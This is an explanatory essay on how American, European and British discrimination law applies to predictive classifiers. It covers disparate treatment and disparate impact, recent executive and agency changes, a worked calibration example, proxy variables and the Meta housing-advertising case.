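# How discrimination law and theory apply to predictive models: disparate treatment, disparate impact and statistical generalisation

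## The two legal theories and how a predictive classifier works

Discrimination law forbids employers, lenders, landlords and public bodies from discriminating on the basis of protected attributes, such as race, sex or religion. In the United States, a claim can allege either disparate treatment or disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disproportionately burdens a protected group without sufficient justification, whatever the intent. European and British lawyers make a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination.

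Legislators and judges developed both theories with human decisions in mind, such as a foreman's refusal to promote Black workers or a personnel office's use of a written test. Many such decisions now depend on a classifier, a rule learned from past cases that sorts people by a predicted outcome, such as whether they will do a job well or repay a loan. A classifier has no motives, and nobody wrote the rule in advance, so it is not obvious how the two theories apply to it or to the people who built it.

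Disparate treatment is the more familiar theory. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on employment discrimination, makes it unlawful to refuse to hire a person "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". Employers seldom announce such a reason, so courts let plaintiffs prove it indirectly. The textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* describes one common method. A rejected applicant shows that she belongs to a protected group and was qualified, and that the employer kept the post open or gave it to someone outside the group. The employer must then offer a legitimate reason for the rejection, and the applicant must prove that it is a pretext.

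Much of the evidence in disparate treatment cases comes from comparing how employees were treated. A Stanford AI Lab guide for machine-learning researchers gives the example of a company whose rule is to fire anyone charged with theft. Firing a Black employee under that rule looks even-handed on its own, but not if the company only suspends white employees facing the same charge. These employees are "similarly situated", meaning that one would expect them to be treated the same.

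### Griggs and the three-step case

The theory of disparate impact comes from a dispute at a power station in Draper, North Carolina. Duke Power employed 95 people there, 14 of them Black, and 13 of the 14 sued. Before Title VII took effect on July 2, 1965, the company had openly confined Black employees to one department, Labor, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other four. Since 1955 it had also required new employees to have a high school diploma to work anywhere except Labor. When it stopped confining Black employees to Labor in 1965, it extended the diploma rule to anyone who wanted to transfer out of that department. On July 2 it added two aptitude tests for new employees who wanted to work outside Labor.

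That September the company let existing employees without a diploma transfer if they passed two tests, one of general intelligence and one of mechanical comprehension. The pass marks were near the national median for high school graduates, so the tests would have screened out about half of them. The requirements didn't mention race, but in the 1960 census 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, had found that 58% of white test-takers and 6% of Black test-takers passed a battery that included the same two tests.

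The lower courts found no discriminatory purpose behind the requirements, and the company's payment of two-thirds of the tuition for employees finishing high school was some evidence of good will. The Supreme Court accepted the lower courts' finding but still ruled for the workers. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for all eight participating justices that Title VII also forbids "practices that are fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". An employer could keep such a practice only by showing business necessity, which Burger explained as a relationship between the requirement and job performance.

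Duke Power could not show this. It had adopted both requirements without studying whether they predicted job performance. A vice president testified that the company thought they would improve the general quality of the workforce. White employees without diplomas who had joined before the diploma rule continued to perform satisfactorily and win promotions. Burger wrote that a test must measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

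People have read *Griggs* in two ways, and the facts support both. On one reading, disparate impact is a way to catch intent that an employer has hidden well. Duke Power introduced new job requirements on the very day it lost the right to exclude Black workers, which invites suspicion. On the other reading, disparate impact stops employers from passing on past disadvantage. The opinion puts more weight on this reading. The plaintiffs had received an inferior education in segregated schools, and a test that rewarded good schooling would carry that disadvantage into the workplace even if nobody at Duke Power wished it. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* treats this second reading as a matter of distributive justice, and reports a common view that its influence on the doctrine has waned. If a classifier's builders plainly had no discriminatory motive, the first reading gives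 little reason to apply disparate impact to it, but the second makes their innocence irrelevant.

Congress wrote the theory into Title VII in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The amended text in the U.S. Code gives a case three steps:

1. The plaintiff demonstrates that the employer uses "a particular employment practice" that causes a disparate impact. She must normally single out the practice responsible, but if she can show that the parts of the decision process "are not capable of separation for analysis", she may challenge the process as a whole.
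2. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". An employer who instead shows that the practice does not cause the disparity has no need to justify it.
3. Even if the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

The statute defines an alternative only by reference to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the alternative must be available, have less disparate impact and serve the employer's legitimate needs.

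*What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) illustrates the sequence with a stockroom that hires only people at least six feet tall, which excludes far more women than men. The employer argues that staff have to reach the top shelves efficiently, and the applicants reply that it could buy step stools. Private plaintiffs can still bring such cases under Title VII, although a 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority.

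The two theories also differ in the defences they allow. Business necessity is a defence to disparate impact, but the statute expressly rules it out for intentional discrimination. An employer who includes race in a hiring model therefore cannot justify doing so by proving that it makes the predictions more accurate. If a model leaves race out but still produces a racial disparity, its predictive accuracy may be most of the employer's defence.

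### Where the Constitution requires purpose

*Griggs* interpreted a statute. Five years later the Supreme Court had to decide whether the same reasoning applied to the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which binds governments. The case concerned Test 21, a written test of vocabulary and reading on which applicants to the Washington, D.C. police had to score at least 40 out of 80. Black applicants failed at four times the rate of white applicants. The Court of Appeals applied the *Griggs* standard, treated the police department's intentions as irrelevant, and found a constitutional violation.

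In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that judgment. Justice Byron White, writing for the majority, held that a neutral law does not violate equal protection merely because it burdens one race more than another; the challenger must show a discriminatory purpose. White added that a court may infer this purpose from all the facts together, including unequal results. In some cases, such as the near-total absence of Black citizens from juries, the results are so hard to explain on other grounds that they may be enough in practice to prove a violation. The facts in *Davis* weighed against inferring a discriminatory purpose, because the department had worked to recruit Black officers and 44% of its recruits since August 1969 were Black.

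White's main worry was that a broader rule would put too many laws in doubt. Taxes, welfare rules and licensing requirements often burden the poor, and so the average Black citizen, more than the affluent. If disparity alone were enough to question a law, courts would have to re-examine a great many of them. He left any such extension to legislatures. The legal theories available against a classifier therefore depend on who uses it and which law applies. A private company that screens job applicants with a model faces both Title VII theories, as does a city that screens police recruits, because Congress extended Title VII to public employers in 1972. But someone who challenges a government's model on constitutional grounds alone, for instance over a benefits decision, must prove discriminatory purpose, and unequal results will rarely be enough by themselves.

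A less famous part of the decision concerns which outcome a test has to predict. The evidence for Test 21 was a study linking scores to results in the police training course. Nobody had shown that the scores predicted performance as an officer. The majority accepted the training results as sufficient, even under standards like those of Title VII. Everyone who builds a classifier also has to decide which outcome it should predict.

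### What the law is for

A half-century-old disagreement about the purpose of discrimination law underlies these doctrines. On the anticlassification view, the law exists to stop institutions from sorting people by protected attributes, while on the antisubordination view it exists to stop practices that keep some groups below others. *The Strange Career of Antisubordination* (Driver, 2024) traces the modern form of the antisubordination view to a 1976 article by the legal scholar Owen Fiss. It also quotes a later definition by Reva Siegel, under which a government acts wrongly when its practices hold "historically oppressed groups" in a lower social position. *From Colorblindness to Antibalkanization* (Siegel, 2011) describes the usual contrast as one between a concern with individualism and a concern with inequalities in group status.

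The two views often lead to the same conclusion. School segregation sorted children by race and marked Black children as inferior, so it is wrong under both views. Their supporters disagree about affirmative action, which sorts people by race to raise a disadvantaged group. Those who hold the anticlassification view reject it because it sorts by race. Most antisubordination scholars accept it, but Driver shows that judges from William O. Douglas to Clarence Thomas have used the antisubordination principle against racial preferences, arguing that they stamp their beneficiaries as inferior. Applying the principle to a case therefore requires first deciding which practices subordinate people.

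Disparate treatment fits anticlassification well. Disparate impact is easier to explain as antisubordination, although a supporter of anticlassification can accept it as a way to uncover hidden sorting. In cases about human hiring, judges could often rule without choosing between the two theories. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, argue that data-driven decisions make the tension between anticlassification and antisubordination more apparent. A model can leave out every protected attribute and still reproduce an old hierarchy, and the most direct way to correct this may be to take the protected attribute into account.

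### How a classifier is made

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two programs that people tend to confuse. The "trainer" uses records of past cases to produce the "screener", a rule that gives each new applicant a score. People choose what goes into the trainer, and a lawyer looking for discrimination will want to know about those choices.

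An employer must first choose a target, the outcome that the model will predict. Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the EEOC in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* that someone must turn the vague wish for good people into a specific, measurable property, and that reasonable people will disagree about which. The target could be sales revenue, a supervisor's rating, or whether the employee is still in the job after a year. A protected group may do well on one of these and badly on another, so the choice can create or remove a disparity before any computation starts.

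The next component is a set of past cases, each labelled with the recorded value of the target for that person. The trainer treats these labels as true. If supervisors gave disabled workers lower ratings for equally good work, the model will learn to predict worse performance for disabled workers and for people whose records resemble theirs. An employer also has performance records only for people it hired, so if it turned away most older applicants, it will have few examples of successful older employees for the model to learn from.

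Then the employer picks the inputs, which are the facts about each person that the model may use, such as qualifications, years of experience and answers to a questionnaire. No list of inputs captures everything relevant, and the gaps can hurt some groups more than others. Barocas and Selbst give the example of a college's reputation, which is easy to look up but may reveal little about skill. If members of a protected group attend well-known colleges less often, a model that relies on reputation will overlook a larger share of its able members. Some permitted inputs are also proxies, meaning that they carry information about a protected attribute.

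With these in place the trainer fits a score. In a simple model each input has a weight, and the trainer adjusts the weights until its predictions come as close as possible to the labels. In symbols, if Y = 1 means that a person performs well and x stands for that person's inputs, the score is an estimate of

P(Y = 1 | X = x),

the probability of good performance among people with those inputs. A score of 0.8 means that about eight in ten such people do well. It gives no hint as to which eight. This is statistical generalisation, judging a person by what is usual among people who share some of their features. Employers who rely on diplomas do the same thing with one feature and without the arithmetic.

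Last, someone sets a cut-off, the score above which the employer selects a person. The cut-off may depend on the number of vacancies or the cost of a bad hire. Lowering it increases the number of people selected without changing anyone's score, so a complaint about the cut-off is separate from a complaint about the model.

Reading the code of such a system rarely reveals what it will do. Kleinberg and colleagues nonetheless think discrimination should be easier to prove with such a system than with human managers, who may lie about their reasons or not know them. An investigator can inspect the training data, see which target the builders chose, and rerun the screener with one fact about an applicant changed. The argument holds only if the employer has kept the data and has to hand them over, so they want the law to require both. With these records, an investigator can examine whether a disparity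 comes from the target, the inputs, a badly fitted rule, or a real difference between groups in the outcome, which may itself result from something like unequal schools.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people, each in group A or group B, apply to an employer for 400 jobs. The groups differ in a protected attribute. The employer has a classifier that predicts whether an applicant will perform well in the job, without using group membership as an input. To keep the arithmetic short, the model gives only three different scores, and the labels are accurate.

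| Score | Group A: applicants | Group A: would perform well | Group B: applicants | Group B: would perform well | Decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.8 | 300 | 240 | 100 | 80 | Select |
| 0.5 | 180 | 90 | 140 | 70 | Reject |
| 0.2 | 120 | 24 | 160 | 32 | Reject |
| **Total** | **600** | **354** | **400** | **182** | |

The scores are calibrated, meaning that people with the same score are equally likely to have the outcome, whichever group they belong to. Among applicants who score 0.8, for instance, 80% would perform well in both group A (240 of 300) and group B (80 of 100). An employer who knows an applicant's score would therefore learn nothing more about their prospects from their group.

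The groups nevertheless differ in their base rates, the share of each group that has the outcome. In group A it is 354 of 600, or 59%; in group B it is 182 of 400, or 45.5%. Each base rate is the average score in the group:

- Group A: (300 × 0.8 + 180 × 0.5 + 120 × 0.2) ÷ 600 = 0.59
- Group B: (100 × 0.8 + 140 × 0.5 + 160 × 0.2) ÷ 400 = 0.455

The gap arises because half of group A scores 0.8 and only a quarter of group B does. The employer fills the 400 places by selecting everyone who scores 0.8 and nobody who scores lower. This selects 300 people from group A and 100 from group B.

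## Which discrimination claims the law allows

The employer's model in the example leaves out group membership, so a rejected applicant from group B would have little to support a claim of disparate treatment unless she could show that someone chose the inputs to keep her group out. Disparate impact is the more promising theory, since the employer selects half of group A and only a quarter of group B. But whether she can use it depends on where she lives and what she applied for. The same scores and cut-off might support a claim if she was refused a job but not if she was refused a car loan.

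In the United States, it also matters who brings the case. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to the order, the theory presumes discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes, and so pushes businesses to balance their numbers by race. The FTC, the federal consumer-protection agency, adopted this reasoning in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* and promised to bring no disparate-impact claims. A president cannot repeal a statute by executive order, but can tell agencies which cases to drop and which rules to rewrite.

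| Decision | Federal statute | Can a private person sue over impact alone? | What federal agencies have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Title VII | Yes, under the text of the statute | The EEOC closes charges that allege only impact |
| Housing, including home loans | Fair Housing Act | Yes, under a 2015 Supreme Court decision | The housing department proposed deleting its impact rule |
| Other credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Unsettled | Regulators now say no |
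| Federally funded programmes | Title VI | No, since 2001 | The Justice Department repealed its own impact rules |

### Employment and housing

Title VII most clearly allows disparate impact claims, because Congress wrote them into the statute. Before suing, an applicant must file a charge with the EEOC, which can investigate it. Under a memorandum of September 15, 2025, the EEOC closes charges that allege only disparate impact and sends the person a letter permitting a private suit. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes a challenge to this policy by a former Amazon delivery driver. She had complained that strict delivery quotas left no time for bathroom breaks and that this was harder on women. When the EEOC dismissed her charge, she sued the agency, arguing that the law requires it to investigate.

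The loss of an EEOC investigation matters more when the employer uses a classifier. EEOC investigators can demand an employer's records, but an applicant who sues on her own seldom sees the training data until a judge allows her case to proceed.

Other statutes cover age and disability. The Americans with Disabilities Act expressly covers selection criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out" disabled people. In 2005 the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims for age discrimination, but two federal appeals courts have since held that only employees, not job applicants, can bring them.

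In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act of 1968 allows disparate impact claims, though the Act doesn't mention them. A Dallas non-profit had complained that Texas awarded too many tax credits for low-income housing in Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The Court held that a discrimination statute covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the mindset of actors, and if that reading fits the statute's purpose. The Act makes it unlawful to refuse to sell or rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of race, and the Court took the quoted phrase to refer to consequences. Title VII has a similar phrase, "otherwise adversely affect".

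Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion also set limits. A plaintiff cannot rely on a statistical disparity alone but must show that the defendant's policy caused it, and the defendant must be allowed to explain what valid interest the policy serves. Without these safeguards, Kennedy wrote, defendants might resort to racial quotas. The non-profit then lost in the trial court because it had not identified a specific policy that caused the disparity. A tenant who challenges a landlord's screening model should find it easier to identify such a policy, since a model is more specific than years of discretionary awards.

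In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed deleting its disparate-impact regulation and leaving the subject to the courts. Tenants could still bring disparate-impact claims if the regulation were deleted, because those claims rest on the Supreme Court's reading of the Fair Housing Act.

### Credit and federally funded programmes

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" for credit on the basis of race, sex, age and several other attributes. It has no phrase like "otherwise make unavailable", but the Federal Reserve Board read it to cover disparate impact in 1977. The Board relied on reports in which congressional committees told courts and agencies to look at effects and use *Griggs* as a guide. Some lower courts adopted the Board's reading, but the Supreme Court has never decided the question.

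The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which now writes the rules under the act, abandoned that reading in a rule that took effect in July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* quotes the bureau's conclusion that the act lacks the "effects-based language" needed for disparate-impact liability. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, agreed on June 12, 2026. Its *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) applies the *Inclusive Communities* test and finds only words about intent in the act. It discounts the committee reports, which accompanied a 1976 amendment that added protected attributes but did not change the meaning of "discriminate against".

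This textual argument is good but has one weakness. *Inclusive Communities* also allowed impact claims under the housing act's section on home loans, which, like the credit act, lacks the phrase "otherwise make unavailable". The office replies that the Court treated that section as an outgrowth of a neighbouring one that contains the phrase. The Court said so little about it that a judge could accept or reject this reply. In 2018 the office itself had informally advised that the impact reading of the credit act was reasonable. Courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so the office now asks which reading is best, and judges owe no deference to the bureau's new rule.

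A rejected borrower can therefore still argue that the credit act covers disparate impact, but can no longer rely on the regulation that earlier plaintiffs used. Mortgage applicants can also sue under the Fair Housing Act. A bank that uses one model to score applicants for mortgages and car loans could be liable for the model's effects on the mortgage applicants but not for the same effects on the car loan applicants.

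Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, such as universities and state benefits agencies. The statute covers only intentional discrimination, but federal agencies issued regulations under it that also forbade practices with an unjustified disparate impact. Martha Sandoval tried to enforce such a regulation against Alabama, which gave its driving test only in English. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) the Supreme Court held, by five to four, that private parties cannot sue to enforce these regulations, which left enforcement to the agencies.

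In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the provisions on discriminatory effects from its Title VI regulations, saying the statute had never authorised them. Bloomberg Government's *Labor Department Seeks to Alter Bias Shields for Grant Programs* (2026) reported in March that the Labor Department had sent the White House a rule cutting back its own regulations for funded programmes. Someone whom a state benefits agency wrongly flags for fraud because of a model therefore has to prove discriminatory purpose under Title VI, much as she would under the Constitution.

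### The argument that impact liability causes discrimination

Title VII expressly authorises impact claims in employment, so the executive branch challenged them on constitutional rather than textual grounds. It did so in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), issued on June 9 at the request of the EEOC's chair.

The office starts from the rule that the government may not discriminate by race or make others do so on its behalf. It then argues that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so an employer that is liable for disparities has to watch the racial results of everything it does. If the results look bad, the employer's safest course is to change the requirement until they look better. The office regards that change as racial discrimination even if the new requirement never mentions race, because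 the employer's purpose was to alter the racial balance. The office's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' exam on which white candidates had done best. The office concludes that, under the EEOC's reading of Title VII, the government presses employers to do what the Constitution forbids the government itself to do.

To avoid striking down the statute, the office reads it more narrowly, drawing on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a case about congressional districts. Congress had amended section 2 of the Voting Rights Act to prohibit certain discriminatory results, but the Supreme Court held in *Callais* that section 2 "imposes liability only when the circumstances give rise to a strong inference" of intentional discrimination. The office reads Title VII the same way, treating disparate impact as a method of detecting hidden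 intent. This is the narrower of the two readings of *Griggs*, and under it people who build a classifier without intending to discriminate face little risk of liability.

The office then changes what each side has to prove. An employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The office presumes that background checks, aptitude tests, SAT scores and high school graduation requirements are job-related, and would impose liability only for practices with "no plausible job-relatedness". This is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, which struck down requirements of this kind. The office answers that there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power, but the Supreme Court ruled for the workers without finding intentional discrimination. The 1991 amendments also require the employer to "demonstrate" that its practice is job-related,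 and Congress defined that word to include the burden of persuasion, much of which the office's presumption would remove.

The second limit is strict causation. The plaintiff must prove that the challenged practice itself, rather than "external factors" or the employer's other practices, caused the disparity. If unequal schools are the reason a smaller share of group B gets a high score in the worked example, the employer could argue that the schools caused the disparity and the model only recorded it. Duke Power could have said the same about segregated schools, but the Court found it enough that the company's tests turned poor schooling into lost jobs. If a plaintiff instead had to show that the model created the underlying difference, few claims against accurate models would survive. The office's wording leaves room for that stricter requirement.

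Finally, the plaintiff must identify an alternative practice that has less disparate impact and serves the employer equally well, considering cost. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins. The office draws this standard partly from *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, which the Supreme Court decided on June 5, 1989. However, the statute defines an alternative by the law as it stood on June 4, the day before that decision. Four justices had used similar language in 1988, which gives the office's standard some support, but they were not a majority.

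If courts accepted all three limits, the employer in the example would almost certainly win, because its scores predict performance equally well in both groups and the standard requires much less than that. An employer that had bought a model and never tested it might also win if the model's connection to the job sounded plausible.

### The reply from former officials

Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises a rebuttal that former leaders of the EEOC published on July 1, 2026. Two of them, Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, had chaired the agency. The former officials point out that since 1964 Title VII has forbidden practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of employment opportunities, which refers to effects. They object that the office relies on Justice Antonin Scalia's concurring opinion in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined. They argue that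 *Callais* arose from deliberate race-based districting and is no guide to employment law. They also say the office offers no evidence for its claim that impact liability pushes employers into race-based decisions.

The objection about the statute is sound, because the office itself describes the terms of section 2 as vague, whereas in Title VII Congress spelled out who must prove what. The objection about evidence is also fair. The office cites judges and legal scholars who predicted quotas, and one city that threw out an exam, but no study of how employers behave.

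The former officials are less convincing when they suggest that the Supreme Court has already resolved the constitutional problem. The majority in *Ricci* expressly left it open, and even the justices who extended impact liability to housing in *Inclusive Communities* worried about it. The present Court could agree with the office about the danger, as it did for voting in *Callais*, and still doubt that the text contains the three limits.

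The former officials call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers examine whether their hiring software creates unjustified barriers. They fear that the opinion will encourage employers to use AI tools that nobody has validated against the requirements of the job. An employer who can rely on the presumption of job-relatedness does have less reason to pay for a validation study.

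### What remains in force

The opinions do not change the statutes or bind the courts. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the Title VII opinion binds only the EEOC, which asked for it. Private plaintiffs can still sue under the three-step test Congress enacted in 1991, and an employer who relies on the office's version of the law risks having a judge reject it.

The EEOC is withdrawing its own guidance. On October 8, 2026, it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on criminal-record checks, according to Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. It also plans a larger change to the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, which four federal agencies adopted to explain how to measure adverse impact and validate a selection procedure. The EEOC scheduled a final rule rescinding its interpretive provisions for November 2026, to take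 effect in January 2027. By October it had sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Rescinding the guidelines may not help employers much. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out that employers could still face the same lawsuits but would lose the accepted method of defending themselves. Courts might still apply the guidelines' principles, since these reflect decades of testing practice and case law.

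Several states are moving the other way. New York amended its Human Rights Law in December 2025 to confirm that an employment practice can be unlawful because of its effects, whatever the employer intended. In the same month, New Jersey adopted disparate-impact rules that cover employment, housing and lending, and that discuss automated decision tools. California has explicitly applied its employment discrimination law to automated hiring systems since October 2025, and requires employers to keep the relevant data for four years. Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk AI systems covered differential impact as well as differential treatment, but the legislature postponed the act before it took effect. A company that screens applicants nationwide with one model therefore has to satisfy the strictest of these states, or run different models in different places.

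### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe and Britain

European Union law defines direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably than another because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts people with a protected attribute at a particular disadvantage. A defendant can justify indirect discrimination by showing a legitimate aim and means that are "appropriate and necessary". Direct discrimination generally has no such defence unless it is based on age, though the law also makes narrow exceptions for genuine occupational requirements.

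EU law protects some attributes in more areas than others. The directive on race covers employment, education, social protection, and goods and services, including housing. The directive on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation covers only employment and training. A lender's model that disadvantages an ethnic minority therefore falls under EU law, but one that disadvantages older borrowers may fall only under national law.

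Britain's Equality Act 2010 covers nine protected characteristics in one statute and applies, with exceptions, to employers, landlords, service providers and public authorities. Indirect discrimination can be justified only if the practice is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". This test applies to government departments as well as private firms, so a British benefits claimant can challenge a model's unequal effects without proving that anyone intended them.

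British judges also take a more generous view of causation than the Office of Legal Counsel does. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants had to pass a skills assessment to become eligible for promotion. Ethnic minority and older candidates passed less often, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants had to show that the assessment put their group at a disadvantage and that they had suffered it themselves, but they did not have to explain the difference in pass rates. An employer could still defeat an individual claim by proving that the person failed for some unrelated reason, such as not turning up. This is a large advantage for someone challenging a complicated model, who may be able to prove that it scores her group lower long before anyone can say which inputs are responsible.

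Direct discrimination is broader in Britain too, because it does not require a discriminatory motive. In 1985 Eastleigh council let people of state pension age swim free, when that age was 60 for women and 65 for men. Peter James had to pay and his wife did not, although both were 61. The council only wanted to help people on low incomes, and it did not ask swimmers their sex. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990) the House of Lords nevertheless found direct sex discrimination, because the pension age the council used depended on sex.

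## Testing for disparate treatment when other data stand in for race or sex

A classifier can separate men from women without using their sex, as Eastleigh's pension-age rule did. It can use postcodes, job titles and browsing habits instead, often without anyone having chosen them for that purpose. The American tests for disparate treatment suit cases where a person, such as a foreman, either took race into account or did not. Their results are less certain when a model never receives an applicant's race but receives plenty of data that reveal it.

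### Checking whether the attribute is an input

The simplest test is to check whether race or sex is among the model's inputs. This check is more reliable than any available for human decisions. A lender can prove that race was not an input to its model, but, as Gillis and Spiess (2019) point out in *Big Data and Discrimination*, nobody can rule out that a mortgage broker who met a borrower in person took the borrower's race into account.

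But removing the attribute does little if the other inputs jointly encode it. In the hiring example, 400 of the 1,000 applicants belong to group B. Suppose that 40% of group B and 20% of group A once took a certain evening course. If an applicant took it, the probability that she belongs to group B rises from 40% to 57%, which is a weak clue. Now suppose the employer has five such inputs, each twice as common in group B and otherwise unrelated to one another. Each one doubles the odds, so for an applicant who has all five the odds of belonging to group B are

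(400 ÷ 600) × 2⁵ ≈ 21 to 1,

a probability of about 96%. Real inputs overlap, so each adds less than this, but a lender or a social network may hold hundreds of them.

In an early simulation, Gillis and Spiess tested what happens when a lender removes race from the inputs to an algorithm that predicts default. They used records of mortgage applications made around Boston in 1990, but had to simulate the defaults because the records showed only which applications succeeded. The algorithm learned from 2,000 past clients, with about fifty variables each, and then scored 2,000 new ones. When Gillis and Spiess removed race, the differences in predicted risk between white, Black and Hispanic applicants barely changed. When they also removed the ten variables most correlated with race, the differences shrank but did not disappear.

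The gap persisted because the groups differed in the variables that predicted default, as do the two groups in the worked example. Gillis and Spiess assumed that race had no effect on default beyond the other variables, so reconstructing race would have done little to improve the algorithm's predictions. People sometimes cite the result as proof that algorithms reconstruct race, which it does not show. A disparity that remains after race is removed may come from a substitute for race or from ordinary predictors that are unevenly distributed between groups, and it is impossible to tell which from the list of inputs.

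A case about housing advertisements gives clearer evidence of encoding. In June 2022 the federal government sued Meta, Facebook's owner, under the Fair Housing Act. The complaint, U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2022), describes a tool called Lookalike Audience, which took an advertiser's list of customers and found other users who resembled them. To settle an earlier lawsuit, Facebook had agreed to stop the tool from considering sex, age, religious views, zip code and membership of Facebook groups for housing, credit and job advertisements. Testers then gave the old and new versions a list made up only of men. The old version's audience for the advertisement was 99% male, and the new version's was more than 95% male. The test shows that the remaining data can still contain a lot of information about sex after the company removes the field for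 it, although an all-male list is an extreme case, since a tool for finding similar people should return mostly men.

Cofone (2019), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, concludes that blocking protected attributes will rarely protect the groups concerned. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a survey of 75 American bills, warns that banning these inputs may even help companies defend proxy discrimination, because they can show that their models don't use the banned attributes.

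### Looking for someone who intended the result

A landlord who turns away applicants from certain postcodes because he wants no Black tenants is as liable as one who asks about race. Barocas and Selbst call the deliberate use of data to hide such a motive "masking". Masking is clearly unlawful but hard to prove.

The Meta complaint shows how a plaintiff might prove that a company knew what its proxy stood for. Facebook let advertisers include or exclude users by "ethnic affinity", with values such as "African American (US)". In November 2016 it acknowledged that housing advertisers could do this and said it would disable the feature for them. Within a year it had renamed the category "multicultural affinity", left the classifications unchanged, and approved rental advertisements that excluded the same groups. Facebook maintained that the category recorded users' interest in a culture, not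 their race. The government quoted a Facebook executive who had told a conference audience that the system knew "who is in the African American demographic". Renaming a category without changing it, and promoting it in terms that contradict the legal defence, are good evidence of a company's knowledge.

A rule that an algorithm has learned from data usually leaves no such trail. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* lists the people whose intentions might count: those whose past decisions make up the training data, the developers who selected the data and tested the system, and the users who apply it. A supervisor who marked down women may have been prejudiced even if the engineer who later trained a model on those ratings was not. At least one federal court has accepted that the vendor of a hiring system can be liable as the employer's agent. This gives an applicant another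 possible defendant, but she still has to show a discriminatory motive.

Inspecting the learned rule will not supply one either. Gillis and Spiess fitted the same type of model to ten samples from one population and recorded which variables each version used. The variables differed widely, but the predicted risks for each racial group looked much alike across the versions they compared. An investigator who found a suspicious variable in a lender's model might have found a different variable, and the same disparity, if the lender had drawn another sample.

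A company may also learn about a disparity after building a model and keep using it. Amazon found in 2015 that a résumé screener it had built, but not used, penalised women. Using the screener anyway would probably not have been intentional discrimination under the Constitution. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a state hiring preference for veterans, nearly all of them men. It held that a discriminatory purpose means acting at least partly because of the harm to a group, and that acting in spite of a known harm is not enough.

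In its case against Meta, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Facebook discriminated intentionally by designing and keeping algorithms that relied on data in which protected attributes were encoded. It added that employees had acknowledged in 2018 that removing the attributes as inputs would not stop the skew in who saw advertisements. The department also pleaded disparate impact, so it could have won without proving intent. No judge decided either claim, because Meta settled on the day the complaint was filed. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing and agreed to pay $115,054, the largest civil penalty the Fair Housing Act allowed. Meta also agreed to stop using the audience tool for housing advertisements and built a system to rebalance who sees them. The department said the system would remain under court oversight until June 27, 2026. The settlement gave other companies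 a reason to check who receives their advertisements, but it set no precedent on whether knowingly keeping a proxy amounts to intent.

### Defining a proxy the law should forbid

Even if a model does not use a protected attribute such as race or sex as an input and nobody had a bad motive, a plaintiff might still argue that one of the inputs stands in for that attribute. She then needs a definition of a forbidden proxy. Correlation with the attribute is the easiest criterion to measure, but it covers far too many inputs. Years of experience correlate with age and often with sex, and a law that banned every correlated input would leave employers with very little information to use.

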